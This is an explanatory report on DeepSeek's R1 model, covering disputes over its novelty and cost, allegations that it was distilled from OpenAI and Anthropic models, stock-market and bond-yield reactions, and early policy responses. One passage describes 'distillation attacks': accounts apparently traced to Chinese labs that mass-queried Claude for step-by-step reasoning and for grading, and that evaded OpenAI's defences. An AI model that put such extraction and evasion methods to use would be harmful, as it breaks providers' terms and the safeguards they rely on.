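People arguing over export controls assumed that DeepSeek had achieved something considerable, but engineers, rival companies and sceptics disagreed about what it was. Some thought DeepSeek had found a new way to train a reasoning model. Others thought it had arrived more or less on schedule at a point OpenAI had passed in September 2024. Still others thought it had got there by training on OpenAI's outputs, or that the coverage had made far too much of a low cost figure. One person can hold several of these opinions, because V3, the reinforcement learning that turned it into R1, and the data behind both raise separate questions. Amodei, for instance, admired V3 but thought that R1 was a replication and that the usual cost comparison was wrong.

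### R1-Zero and the case for a breakthrough

The fullest early argument that DeepSeek had found something new concerned R1-Zero, the version trained without worked solutions. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (29 January 2025) claimed that "R1-Zero is more important than R1". ARC Prize is a foundation that runs ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles meant to test whether a system can adapt to new problems. OpenAI had not published how it trained o1, and ARC Prize had supposed that human experts labelled some of the intermediate steps. Expert labels are slow and expensive to produce, and they help a model mainly in the fields they cover. R1-Zero had no such labels, so ARC Prize ran it on the puzzles alongside the other reasoning models.

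| System | Puzzles solved | Average tokens per puzzle | Average cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 14% | 11,000 | $0.11 |
| R1 | 15.8% | 6,000 | $0.06 |
| o1, low setting | 20.5% | 7,000 | $0.43 |
| o1, medium setting | 31% | 13,000 | $0.79 |
| o1, high setting | 35% | 22,000 | $1.31 |
| o3-preview, low setting | 75.7% | 335,000 | $20 |
| o3-preview, high setting | 87.5% | 57 million | $3,400 |

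R1-Zero scored within two points of R1, and ARC Prize saw little of the incoherence that DeepSeek had reported in R1-Zero's output. ARC Prize concluded that a model can learn to reason accurately and legibly without human examples when a program can check its answers. Training could then grow with computing power and the supply of checkable problems, without people having to write solutions. ARC Prize also expected customers to pay for some of the new training data, because their questions can be used in training once a model has answered them and a program has verified the answers.

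The scores give less support to the claim that DeepSeek had matched OpenAI. R1 came near o1 only at o1's lowest setting, and o3-preview, which OpenAI had announced in December, was far ahead of both. DeepSeek's new contribution was a published method that worked. Until then outsiders could only speculate about reasoning models, and Ball wrote that many observers had assumed OpenAI's methods were years ahead of any foreign competitor's. OpenAI's lead lasted four months, and by Ball's account DeepSeek publicly matched o1 before Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta did. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 18 core contributors and well over a hundred others, and credits two of the 18, Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo, with showing that rewarding correct outcomes draws out long chains of reasoning.

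If R1 was a breakthrough, AI was about to advance faster. ARC Prize thought that an open recipe would bring in more teams and raise the chance of quickly reaching AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people in all areas). Ball thought reasoning models might surpass the best humans in some areas of mathematics and coding within a year. This view would have been weaker if the method had stalled outside contest problems, or if developers had needed large amounts of human reasoning to take it further. On the second point, ARC Prize predicted that a scaled-up R1-Zero could beat its puzzles without human examples.

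Researchers took up R1's training method. In September 2025 *Nature* published a revised, peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's paper, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* collected reactions. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said that almost all work that year on reinforcement learning in language models might have been inspired by R1 "one way or another". Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, who had reviewed the paper, said other groups were trying to extend its methods beyond mathematics and coding. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, treats R1's training as the standard reference for this kind of work.

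However, R1's recipe became standard, rather than R1-Zero's. The handbook recommends starting with a few thousand worked examples, because a model that goes straight into reinforcement learning may mix languages or repeat itself in loops. This requires much less human help than ARC Prize had feared. DeepSeek had R1-Zero, rather than experts, generate solutions for those examples, kept the correct ones, and used human annotators and V3 to make them readable.

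The lack of a reliable check on many tasks was a greater obstacle. DeepSeek wrote that pure reinforcement learning remained an open challenge for tasks such as writing, where no rule can score the answer. R1 was also only slightly better than V3 at software engineering. Code can be checked, but the tests took so long to run that DeepSeek had not used them for reinforcement learning on a large scale. ARC Prize had already concluded that human examples were still necessary for reasoning across a wider range of fields.

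### Amodei and the case that R1 was due

Amodei published a less enthusiastic assessment on the same day as ARC Prize. He thought people should have taken notice a month earlier, when V3 came out. DeepSeek's engineers had improved how V3 managed its key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token, and had pushed the mixture of experts further than before. He found R1 "much less interesting" because it added a stage of reinforcement learning to a strong pretrained model and essentially replicated what OpenAI had done with o1.

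Amodei argued that DeepSeek could do this so soon because companies had spent little on reinforcement learning for reasoning, which was new. Pretraining was already expensive, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. But spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on reinforcement learning was enough to bring huge gains. If each tenfold increase in spending buys a similar improvement, going from $100,000 to $1 million costs $900,000, while going from $100 million to $1 billion costs $900 million. Any company with a good pretrained model can afford the first increase, but few can afford the second. Amodei wrote that companies were already hurrying to raise their spending to hundreds of millions and billions. He called the moment a "crossover point", at which several companies could temporarily produce good reasoning models, and predicted that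 this would "rapidly cease to be true".

Other evidence supports much of this. DeepSeek later reported that the additional training that turned V3 into R1 cost $294,000, within the range of spending where Amodei expected large gains. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) lists two more Chinese models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5, that used the same strategy at smaller scales. Ball was more impressed by R1 than Amodei was, but he agreed that the method was still at an early stage. He reported that OpenAI's researchers compared o1 to GPT-2, the company's primitive 2019 model.

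It is easy to call an event expected once it has happened, and Amodei ran a company that had not yet publicly matched o1 when DeepSeek did. But he also made a forecast. If he was right, R1 was no reason to bring forward his date of 2026 or 2027 for AI smarter than almost all humans. Reasoning models would improve quickly for a while because the new training stage was still cheap, and then the companies with the most chips would pull away. If many companies still kept up after that stage had become expensive, that would be evidence against his view.

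*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares R1 with Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. At its release, K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of reasoning, coding and knowledge tests, level with Claude Opus 4.8 and behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Before K3, the best open-weight model on the index came from another Chinese company, Zhipu AI, and scored about five points below the best closed model. So Chinese companies were still producing good reasoning models eighteen months after R1's release, although Amodei had expected the field to narrow.

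K3 is consistent with the economics behind his forecast. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1, and Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions when demand exceeded its capacity to run the model. Followers may have kept up by spending more, which is compatible with frontier models being expensive. Anthropic says they kept up partly by copying.

### How one model learns from another

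Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of a stronger model, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher many prompts, stores its answers, and fine-tunes the student to make those answers more likely, token by token. The student learns to write similar solutions without having to discover them.

The small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, the smallest with only 1.5 billion parameters, show how well distillation works. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek reported that they outperformed the small models it had tried to train directly by reinforcement learning. A likely reason is that small models rarely solve hard problems unaided, and when every attempt fails, reinforcement learning has nothing to reward. Ball also suggests that a large model forms a richer internal picture of its training data than a small one can, and can pass some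 of it on.

Companies routinely distil their own models, usually to make a cheaper version for customers. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model, which OpenAI's terms of service forbid. The charge against DeepSeek could mean that V3 absorbed ChatGPT's answers from ordinary web pages, that DeepSeek deliberately collected such answers to train V3, or that it trained R1 to imitate o1's solutions. Only the last would make R1's reasoning a copy, and it would have been awkward to do because OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought from users. Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*, thought that the step-by-step answers o1 did show could have been enough.

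### OpenAI's claim and DeepSeek's reply

Rumours that DeepSeek had distilled other companies' models began with V3 in December 2024. On 29 January 2025 OpenAI made the accusation publicly. It told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence of distillation, but in its statement in Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025) it said only that it was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models". David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, spoke of "substantial evidence" on Fox News but did not describe it, and OpenAI declined to give Nolan any details.

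The most specific report came from Bloomberg. According to Data Center Dynamics' account of it, Microsoft's security researchers had noticed large amounts of data leaving through OpenAI developer accounts in late 2024, and believed the accounts were linked to DeepSeek. The timing fits, since V3 came out in December and R1 in January. But OpenAI did not publish proof, and account traffic does not show whether the owner trained a model on the data, or which one. Anyone could at least check Ball's evidence, which was V3's tendency to describe itself as an OpenAI model.

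Others focused less on whether the claim was true than on OpenAI's own conduct and legal position, neither of which shows how R1 learned to reason. 404 Media's *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data* pointed out that OpenAI had built its own models on other people's work without asking or paying. The law firm Winston & Strawn (2025) doubted that OpenAI had patents covering its models' outputs, and thought a claim that DeepSeek had broken OpenAI's user agreement was more promising than an intellectual property claim.

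DeepSeek replied in detail when the *Nature* paper was published in September 2025. In exchanges with the referees, its researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In an appendix, they said that they had pretrained V3 only on web pages and e-books. They had noticed that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from those models indirectly, but they said they had not added such text on purpose. This would explain why V3 identified itself as an OpenAI product, and it means that Ball's evidence is consistent with both deliberate copying and unintentional training on ChatGPT's answers from the web.

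Sun called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Tunstall could not be completely sure, but other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work had persuaded him that DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without OpenAI's examples. The replications are the best evidence on this question because they don't depend on trusting DeepSeek. They show that reinforcement learning can produce this kind of reasoning, but not what DeepSeek did, and DeepSeek has not published its training data.

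The reply covers R1's reasoning examples and V3's pretraining, but not the supervised fine-tuning that made V3 into a chat model. A competitor's answers would be most useful to a developer at that stage, and DeepSeek reused some of V3's fine-tuning data, though not for reasoning, when it trained R1. Still, there is good reason to doubt that R1 learned to reason by imitating o1. DeepSeek concedes that V3 may have learned from OpenAI's models by accident, but the claim that this was deliberate remains unproven.

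### The allegations of 2026

OpenAI returned to the subject in more detail a year later, in a memo sent on 12 February 2026 to the House of Representatives' Select Committee on China. According to a Bloomberg story carried by the Taipei Times (2026), the memo accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and said OpenAI had detected new methods of evading its defences. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), from a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, argued that copying undercut DeepSeek's claim to have needed little money and hardware. It also said that some developers had accused DeepSeek of copying Google's Gemini models after the company updated R1 in 2025.

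Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published eleven days after the memo, attributed over 13 million exchanges with Claude models to the Chinese company MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, or about 1% of the total. For comparison, one fine-tuning stage of R1 used about 800,000 samples. An extra 150,000 exchanges could noticeably improve a model but would not be enough to build one.

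DeepSeek's requests, as Anthropic describes them, had clear uses in training. Some asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which produces examples that teach a model to reason. Others had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, making it the judge in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's engineers had said they lacked a good judge for tasks that no program can check. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts to particular researchers, but it did not publish records that outsiders could examine, and it competes with the companies it accused. It also gave no dates for DeepSeek's requests, so they are not evidence about how DeepSeek made R1.

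Just Security, a legal and policy journal, concluded from the February disclosures that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". In testimony to the House committee in April 2026, Mahmood stated as fact that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack to create R1, and added that DeepSeek had described its use of external data in a paper. *DeepSeek-R1* instead traces the initial reasoning examples to R1-Zero. Also in April 2026, in a memo reported by ASIS International, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Chinese actors of industrial-scale distillation. He warned that copied models could appear to match American ones on selected tests at a fraction of the cost.

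If R1 was a copy, it showed how fast a follower could move but very little about how fast the frontier was moving. DeepSeek could approach the best American models but would struggle to pass them, and would fall behind if it lost access to them. Sacks drew that conclusion in January 2025, when he expected American companies to act against distillation within months and thought this would "definitely slow down some of these copycat models". OpenAI was already closing suspicious accounts, yet K3 was close to the frontier in July 2026. Either the defences did not work, as OpenAI's memo suggests, or copying was not the main reason Chinese companies stayed close. K3's performance does not settle which, because its maker is one of the companies that Anthropic accused. A Chinese model well ahead of every American one in some important ability would be much harder to explain as a copy.

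### Doubts about the cost, the "thinking" and the spending

People who called the episode hype made at least two conflicting accusations. One was that DeepSeek's low cost was an illusion. Another was that the low cost was real and had exposed American spending on AI as a bubble.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that on 28 January 2025 Bank of America called the claim of training a model for $5.58 million "misleading" because it left out research, experiments, algorithms and data. DeepSeek had disclosed those exclusions when it published the figure, so the criticism applies more to those who repeated the figure than to DeepSeek. Amodei accepted the figure for the final run but rejected the popular comparison that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. On this view, R1 did not show that AI had suddenly become cheap to develop, and progress would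 still depend on very large budgets. A comparable model from another small team with a total budget of a few million dollars would have been strong evidence against this view.

Peer review at *Nature* did not end the doubts. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, one of the referees, told Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand". *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, an essay by an AI governance researcher, questioned the paper's claims to innovation and low cost as well as the review itself, and proposed independent audits.

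Some of the excitement came from how R1's reasoning was presented to users. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, while DeepSeek showed R1's. Amodei suspected this was one of the main reasons for the attention, and called it a user interface choice that had nothing to do with the model. DeepSeek had also changed the style of the reasoning. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. Because users find first-person reasoning more engaging, DeepSeek had annotators rewrite sample solutions using "I", and R1 learned to reason that way. In the revised paper, the company warned that this style could lead users to trust R1 more than they should, and that the vivid reasoning mainly reflected DeepSeek's engineering, not human-like intelligence. This doesn't lower R1's scores, but it makes the human-sounding reasoning weak evidence of a leap towards human thought.

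The second accusation, that AI spending was a bubble, moved the most money and is the hardest to trace to a particular source. Taboga attributes it to market commentary in general. If a company could train and run a near-frontier model for a small fraction of what analysts had assumed, then their forecasts of chip sales and data-centre spending were too high. This argument depends on the cost claim that Bank of America disputed. It also assumes that the abilities of January 2025 were roughly what buyers wanted, so that they would use cheaper methods to save money instead of paying for better models. A fall in demand for AI chips would have supported the argument, but Taboga finds that the drop investors feared did not happen in the eighteen months after R1. A bubble can last longer than that, so the spending may still prove excessive.

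## Whether cheaper AI would need fewer chips or more

Investors who sold on Monday 27 January 2025 were acting on one version of the argument that AI was a bubble. They had paid high prices for shares in chipmakers, power companies and data-centre suppliers because they expected AI to need ever more computing, but DeepSeek seemed to have built a strong model using very little of it. However, if cheaper AI attracted enough new users and uses, the industry would need more chips than before.

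### The trading of 27 January

Nvidia's shares closed 17.0% below the previous Friday's close. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) puts the loss in market value at roughly $590 billion, a one-day record for any company. Nvidia was still worth about $2.9 trillion at the close.

The table shows that the losses were uneven. The figures for indices and large technology companies come from Taboga, and those for Marvell, Broadcom and Micron come from *DeepSeek’s market shock* by Intuition, a financial training company. The rest come from Morningstar's *DeepSeek revelation hits US chip stocks, ASX data centres and uranium*.

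| Share or index | What it is | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Vistra | US power company | down more than 25% |
| Marvell | Chip designer | −19% |
| Nvidia | Chip designer | −17.0% |
| Broadcom | Chip designer | −17% |
| ASM International | Dutch maker of chipmaking tools | −12% |
| Micron | Memory-chip maker | −11% |
| ASML | Dutch maker of chipmaking tools | −7% |
| Alphabet | Google's parent company | −4.2% |
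| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | −2.1% |
| Amazon | Retail and cloud computing | +0.2% |
| Meta | Social media | +1.9% |
| Alibaba | Chinese retail and cloud computing | +2.9% |
| Nasdaq 100 | Large companies on the Nasdaq exchange | −3.0% |
| S&P 500 | Large US companies | −1.5% |

Shares also fell in companies far from chip design. BNN Bloomberg's *DeepSeek shows how badly energy industry needs AI for growth* (2025) lists uranium producers, gas-pipeline operators, and makers of power-plant equipment and data-centre cooling systems. These companies' shares had risen over the previous year because investors believed some data centres would use as much electricity as a city. DeepSeek's chatbot was said to need perhaps as little as 10% of the electricity its American rivals used.

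Broadly, companies that sell computing lost value, and some that buy a great deal of it gained. Meta, for example, needs enormous numbers of chips to run AI inside its own products, so cheaper AI would save it money. But Microsoft and Alphabet also buy a great deal of computing, and their shares fell. Both also sell AI services that R1 had undercut on price, and Microsoft had a stake in OpenAI, so their share prices reflected several effects of the news.

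On Tuesday Nvidia's shares rose around 8% and Broadcom's around 2%. Nvidia's had fallen 17%, so they were still about 10% below their price before the fall.

### The argument for selling

Javier Correonero, an analyst at Morningstar, said the case for investing in AI's suppliers had rested on the observation that spending more produced better models. Companies were therefore expected to keep raising their budgets, so analysts could forecast chip sales years ahead. R1 seemed to break the link between spending and quality, which would make those forecasts too high.

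Suppose an analyst expects a cloud company to need 100,000 chips to serve its customers, and a new method then does the same work with a tenth of the computing. The company now needs 10,000 chips, and the chipmaker loses 90% of the order. Electricity use falls in proportion, which explains why investors also sold shares in uranium mining companies. But this calculation assumes that customers ask for no more work than before.

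A day later, in *Despite DeepSeek Disruption, European Chipmakers to See Healthy Demand* (2025), Correonero left his valuations of ASML, ASM International and BE Semiconductor unchanged despite the sell-off, because he thought the news could have mixed effects.

### The rebound argument

The best-known reply came from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who wrote on social media that the "Jevons paradox" had struck again and that use of AI would soar as it became more efficient and accessible. William Stanley Jevons, an English economist, had argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal consumption, because they made steam power worth using in places where it had been too expensive. Nadella had a commercial interest in the argument, since Microsoft had to justify its heavy spending on data centres to shareholders. Amodei argued similarly that companies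 put savings on training into better models.

Whether total spending rises or falls depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand. If the elasticity is *ε* and stays constant, a price cut from *P*<sub>1</sub> to *P*<sub>2</sub> changes the quantity bought and the total spent as follows:

$$\frac{Q_2}{Q_1} = \left(\frac{P_1}{P_2}\right)^{\varepsilon} \qquad\qquad \frac{\text{spending}_2}{\text{spending}_1} = \left(\frac{P_1}{P_2}\right)^{\varepsilon - 1}$$

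Imagine customers who buy 100 billion tokens at $10 per million and so spend $1 million. The price then drops to $1 per million.

| Elasticity | Tokens bought after the cut | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 316 billion | $316,000 |
| 1 | 1 trillion | $1 million |
| 1.5 | 3.2 trillion | $3.2 million |

Cheaper AI raises total spending only if the price elasticity of demand is above 1, which means that a tenfold price cut must increase use more than tenfold. R1 cost developers about 1/27 as much as o1, so a customer who switched would have had to use about 27 times as many tokens to spend as much as before.

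Chip sales can rise with much less growth in demand, because they depend on how much computing the tokens take, and this may fall less than the price does. Suppose the price in the example drops tenfold, but only because the developer has halved the computing per token and accepted a far smaller profit margin. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy 3.16 times as many tokens, each needing half the computing, so the industry needs 58% more computing even though customers spend two-thirds less. The developer would soon struggle to pay for chips out of its revenue and depend on investors for the difference. In January 2025 outsiders could not tell how much of R1's low price came from efficiency and how much from thin margins, so they could not work out how far demand had to grow for chip sales to rise.

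Reasoning models complicate the sum further. A cheaper token does not make a cheaper answer if the answer takes many more of them.

### What the event studies found

Economists often measure the effect of news by comparing a share's actual return with the return that the market's movement would lead them to expect. They call the difference an abnormal return:

$$AR_{i,t} = R_{i,t} - (\alpha_i + \beta_i R_{m,t})$$

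Here *R<sub>i,t</sub>* is the return of share *i* on day *t* and *R<sub>m,t</sub>* is the return of the market. The constants *α<sub>i</sub>* and *β<sub>i</sub>* describe how the share usually moves with the market, and researchers estimate them from earlier data. If a share normally moves 1.5 times as much as the market and the market falls 1.5%, the share would be expected to fall about 2.3%. If it falls 17%, its abnormal return is nearly −15%. Most studies add up the abnormal returns over several days and report the cumulative figure.

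*Silicon Disruption* (2025) finds a significant negative reaction among US semiconductor shares, confirming the fall seen in raw prices. It also reports a stronger effect on specialised AI companies than on the larger ones at the centre of the industry.

Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, a preliminary draft from Singapore Management University, studied companies that might use AI. Zhao counted words connected with generative AI in American companies' earnings calls from 2023 and 2024. The median company had not mentioned the subject, so Zhao classed a company as highly exposed if its managers had mentioned it at all. From 21 to 28 January, highly exposed companies earned an abnormal return about 1.2 percentage points higher than the others. Across the 733 highly exposed companies, this difference came to about $200 billion, a third of Nvidia's loss. AI providers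 and their hardware suppliers, which Zhao examined separately, had an average abnormal return of −4.6%.

Zhao's checks make a coincidence less likely. The gains did not reverse over the following month. No such gap appeared when companies were sorted by how often they had discussed tariffs, another prominent subject that January, or when the test used the six trading days before the release. The effect was stronger among companies short of money, which would benefit most from a low price. It was also stronger among companies with secrets to protect, such as those with large research budgets, which could now run a good model on their own machines instead of sending data to OpenAI.

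This is good evidence that investors expected cheap open models to help the companies that use AI, but it does less to settle the dispute over chips. Zhao found that AI's customers gained and its suppliers lost, which the sellers' argument also implies, since customers would save money at suppliers' expense. A rebound requires customers to expand their use by more than the price falls, and their share price gains don't show whether investors expected that. Zhao did find that highly exposed companies were more likely afterwards to discuss adopting open models and to include DeepSeek's models in code they published. Of the 925 Chinese listed companies that replied to Zhao's questions on websites for investors, 23.2% had already deployed DeepSeek and another 31.6% planned to. Companies with something to announce were probably more likely to reply, and deployment can mean anything from a small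 trial to heavy daily use.

Chinese shares reacted differently from American ones. Li's *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch on the Value of Chinese AI* found an average cumulative abnormal return of 5.9% for 152 AI companies listed in mainland China in the ten trading days after the release. Suppliers of computing, such as makers of chips, servers and optical components, kept climbing, reaching a cumulative return of 28.7% after 20 trading days. Companies that apply AI in fields such as education, health care and finance had risen 4.9% after ten days but were down 1.4% after 20.

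So in China the suppliers of computing did best, though by the sellers' argument they should have done worst. Li attributes this to a large unmet need for computing, which a cheaper model would not remove. Other explanations fit equally well. Investors may have expected Chinese companies to replace American suppliers, or expected the government to back an industry that had just produced a famous success.

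Li's estimates also need more caution than the paper gives them. When Li used a market index with more small companies in it, the 20-day result for the full sample changed from +3.6% to −4.2%, although the paper describes the two sets of results as consistent. The significance tests count every company once for each day in the window, so 152 companies become 1,672 observations over eleven days. A company's eleven entries are not independent, so the results look far more certain than they are. Counting each company once would cut the test statistic for the ten-day gain from about 15 to about 4.6. That would still be significant, but shares in one industry tend to move together, which weakens the evidence further.

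### The comparison with Kimi K3

Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compared R1 with Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. K3 was also a Chinese model close to the best American ones, but it was not especially cheap. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, about half what OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, K3 used about twice as many tokens as the typical model, so running a standard set of tests cost only 29% less than with GPT-5.6 Sol. By that measure, K3 gave investors little reason to think the industry would need fewer chips.

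The overall market fell by the same amount each time, but the losses landed in different places.

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | not listed | −35.1% |

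Taboga concludes that investors took R1 as news about how much computing AI requires, and K3 as news that another company could supply a top model at the going price. The companies most exposed to the K3 news were Chinese laboratories that sold similar models and little else. Zhipu had offered the best open-weight model until K3 overtook it. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop open models, but they have large businesses in shopping, games or phones, and their shares moved by less than 4%.

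The comparison supports the idea that R1's low cost hurt Nvidia in 2025 more than the arrival of a strong Chinese model did. It could also reflect that investors had since seen chip sales grow after R1, and so had reason to stay calm about the next Chinese release, whatever it cost to run. Neither period was a clean test, because companies were reporting earnings during both, and in July 2026 investors were also marking down chip shares for other reasons while the war between the United States and Iran escalated again. Taboga therefore treats the figures as descriptions and does not try to isolate the effect of either model.

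### Bond yields and R1

Some researchers prefer to study government bonds rather than shares, because a share price mixes expectations about one company with expectations about the whole economy. If investors came to believe that AI would make everyone much richer, they would have less reason to save for the future, and interest rates should rise. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that long-term US yields tended to fall around major model releases, sometimes by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

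The finding provides almost no evidence about R1. The main sample covers 30 release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four companies that most consistently led the Chatbot Arena rankings, and excludes DeepSeek. An appendix adds 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, including R1, for a total of 44. The pattern there is similar but statistically weaker, and the estimates are averages over groups of releases, with no separate figure for R1.

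Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, comes closer, since 23 of the 47 releases he studied were open models, including R1. The yield on 30-year US government bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. One of several explanations he considers resembles the rebound argument: an open model lets many more companies run AI on their own equipment, and their demand for money to invest would push interest rates up. But in some of his tests, the rise around open releases was hard to distinguish from the general trend. He found no sign that any single release drove the results, and a window of 15 trading days on either side of R1 also includes the releases of a new Google model on 30 January and OpenAI's o3-mini on 31 January.

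### What one day's prices can reveal

Nvidia's 17% fall does not necessarily mean that investors expected demand for chips to shrink, because very different beliefs could have produced it. Investors who were sure that Nvidia had become 17% less valuable would have sold until the price fell by that much. Investors who saw a one-in-three chance that Nvidia would prove worth half as much, and a two-in-three chance that nothing had changed, would have arrived at nearly the same price. The second group would have sold even though they thought the rebound argument was more likely to be right than wrong.

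The closing price also does not separate people who sold because they thought AI needed less computing from people who sold for other reasons. *AI Stock Rout* (Hansen and Alpert, 2025) described worries about the West's dominance in AI and a rethinking of the competition between companies. Someone with those worries might sell Nvidia while expecting the world to buy more chips than ever, from more suppliers. Others sell in a falling market because they expect everyone else to, or because they borrowed to buy shares and need the cash.

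Researchers must also decide which day counts as the event, because the crash came a week after the release. *Silicon Disruption* and Li's study use the launch, while Taboga measures from 24 to 27 January. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) includes R1 twice in its calendar of 29 release dates, once for the launch and once for "market recognition". A study that starts on 20 January and stops after two or three days would miss the crash that made R1 famous among investors.

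### Spending since R1

Chip demand did not fall in the year and a half after R1's release. Nvidia's shares dropped well below their January low during the tariff turmoil of April 2025, but in June they passed their level from before the DeepSeek sell-off and later set records. Taboga reports that the company's revenue was $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion in the same period a year later. Fortune reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter ending on 26 July 2026, including $89 billion from data centres. The total was more than double that of a year earlier.

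Nvidia's biggest customers raised their budgets as well. Tom's Hardware calculated in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent $410 billion on capital investment in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, a rise of 77%. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their planned spending again. These totals include buildings and equipment unrelated to AI, but the companies gave AI as the main reason for the increase.

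The sellers' forecast was therefore wrong over this period, and the figures fit the rebound argument. Taboga calls them the Jevons paradox in practice. However, they would look much the same if R1 had made no difference. Amazon and Meta were already putting billions into data centres before DeepSeek was known outside the industry, and nobody can observe what they would have spent without R1. Nvidia had also been unable to make enough chips for its customers since 2022, as Allen pointed out in the dispute over export controls. Its revenue therefore depended on how fast it could produce chips, and demand could have weakened somewhat after R1 without reducing its sales.

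It is also unclear whether buyers responded to cheaper AI or to better AI. In the rebound argument, people use more because the price has fallen. But companies might instead pay about the same price per token for models that can do more, such as agents that use huge numbers of tokens on long programming tasks. Either would increase chip sales, but only the first is a rebound. List prices suggest that better AI mattered a good deal. Developers paid $60 per million output tokens for o1 in January 2025, and in July 2026 they paid $50 for Claude Fable 5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The cost of matching any given older model fell much further over those eighteen months.

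Taboga's estimates from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models, cover weekly use in trillions of tokens.

| Week beginning | All models | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Share of those four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

In the first year after R1, use on OpenRouter grew 14-fold, but the expensive American models kept almost exactly the same share of it. The shares are more informative than the totals, which overstate growth in the wider market because OpenRouter's own customer base grew and its customers like to switch between models. If low prices had drawn in most of the new use, the cheap open models should have gained share. They might still have increased use indirectly, by pushing the American companies to charge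 less than they otherwise would have.

Cheap models then accounted for most of the growth. Between January and July 2026, weekly use rose by about 50 trillion tokens, of which the four American companies' closed models contributed less than 9 trillion. Some of the rest replaced more expensive models. The US start-up Lindy, for example, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. Investors who sold in January 2025 had expected customers in general to switch like this. But use of the American models nearly tripled in the same six months, so most of the increase must have been new use. This period is the most likely rebound in these figures, but it came a year or more after R1, when developers could also choose cheap open models from Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax.

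## A reason to race, to cooperate or to publish models openly

Investors could check their judgement of R1 against Nvidia's quarterly results, but politicians had no comparable test, and many took a position within days of the crash. Outside China, people drew four policy lessons from the release: the United States should speed up its own AI development, keep DeepSeek out of its government's systems, seek an agreement with China, or publish more of its models. These lessons overlap, and the investor who supplied the slogan for the race also praised R1 as a gift to the world because DeepSeek had published it.

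### The case for speeding up

On 26 January 2025 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and an adviser to the new Trump administration, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, had alarmed the American public in 1957. The next day President Trump told House Republicans in Florida that DeepSeek should be a wake-up call for American industry, which had to be "laser-focused on competing to win". He also welcomed the cheaper method, saying that American companies could spend less and get the same result.

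In *‘AI’s Sputnik Moment’* (2025), Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies used the Sputnik comparison to argue for new policies. He wanted the Trump administration to complete the AI Diffusion Framework, which the administration scrapped that May, and Congress to limit American investment in Chinese technology. He also called for much more energy production and a sturdier electrical grid to supply data centres. Burnham suspected that DeepSeek had timed R1 for Trump's first week in office to shake confidence in American AI, but his only evidence is the date. A more ordinary explanation is that the Lunar New Year holiday was about to begin. Moonshot, another Chinese company, announced its own reasoning model on the same day as R1.

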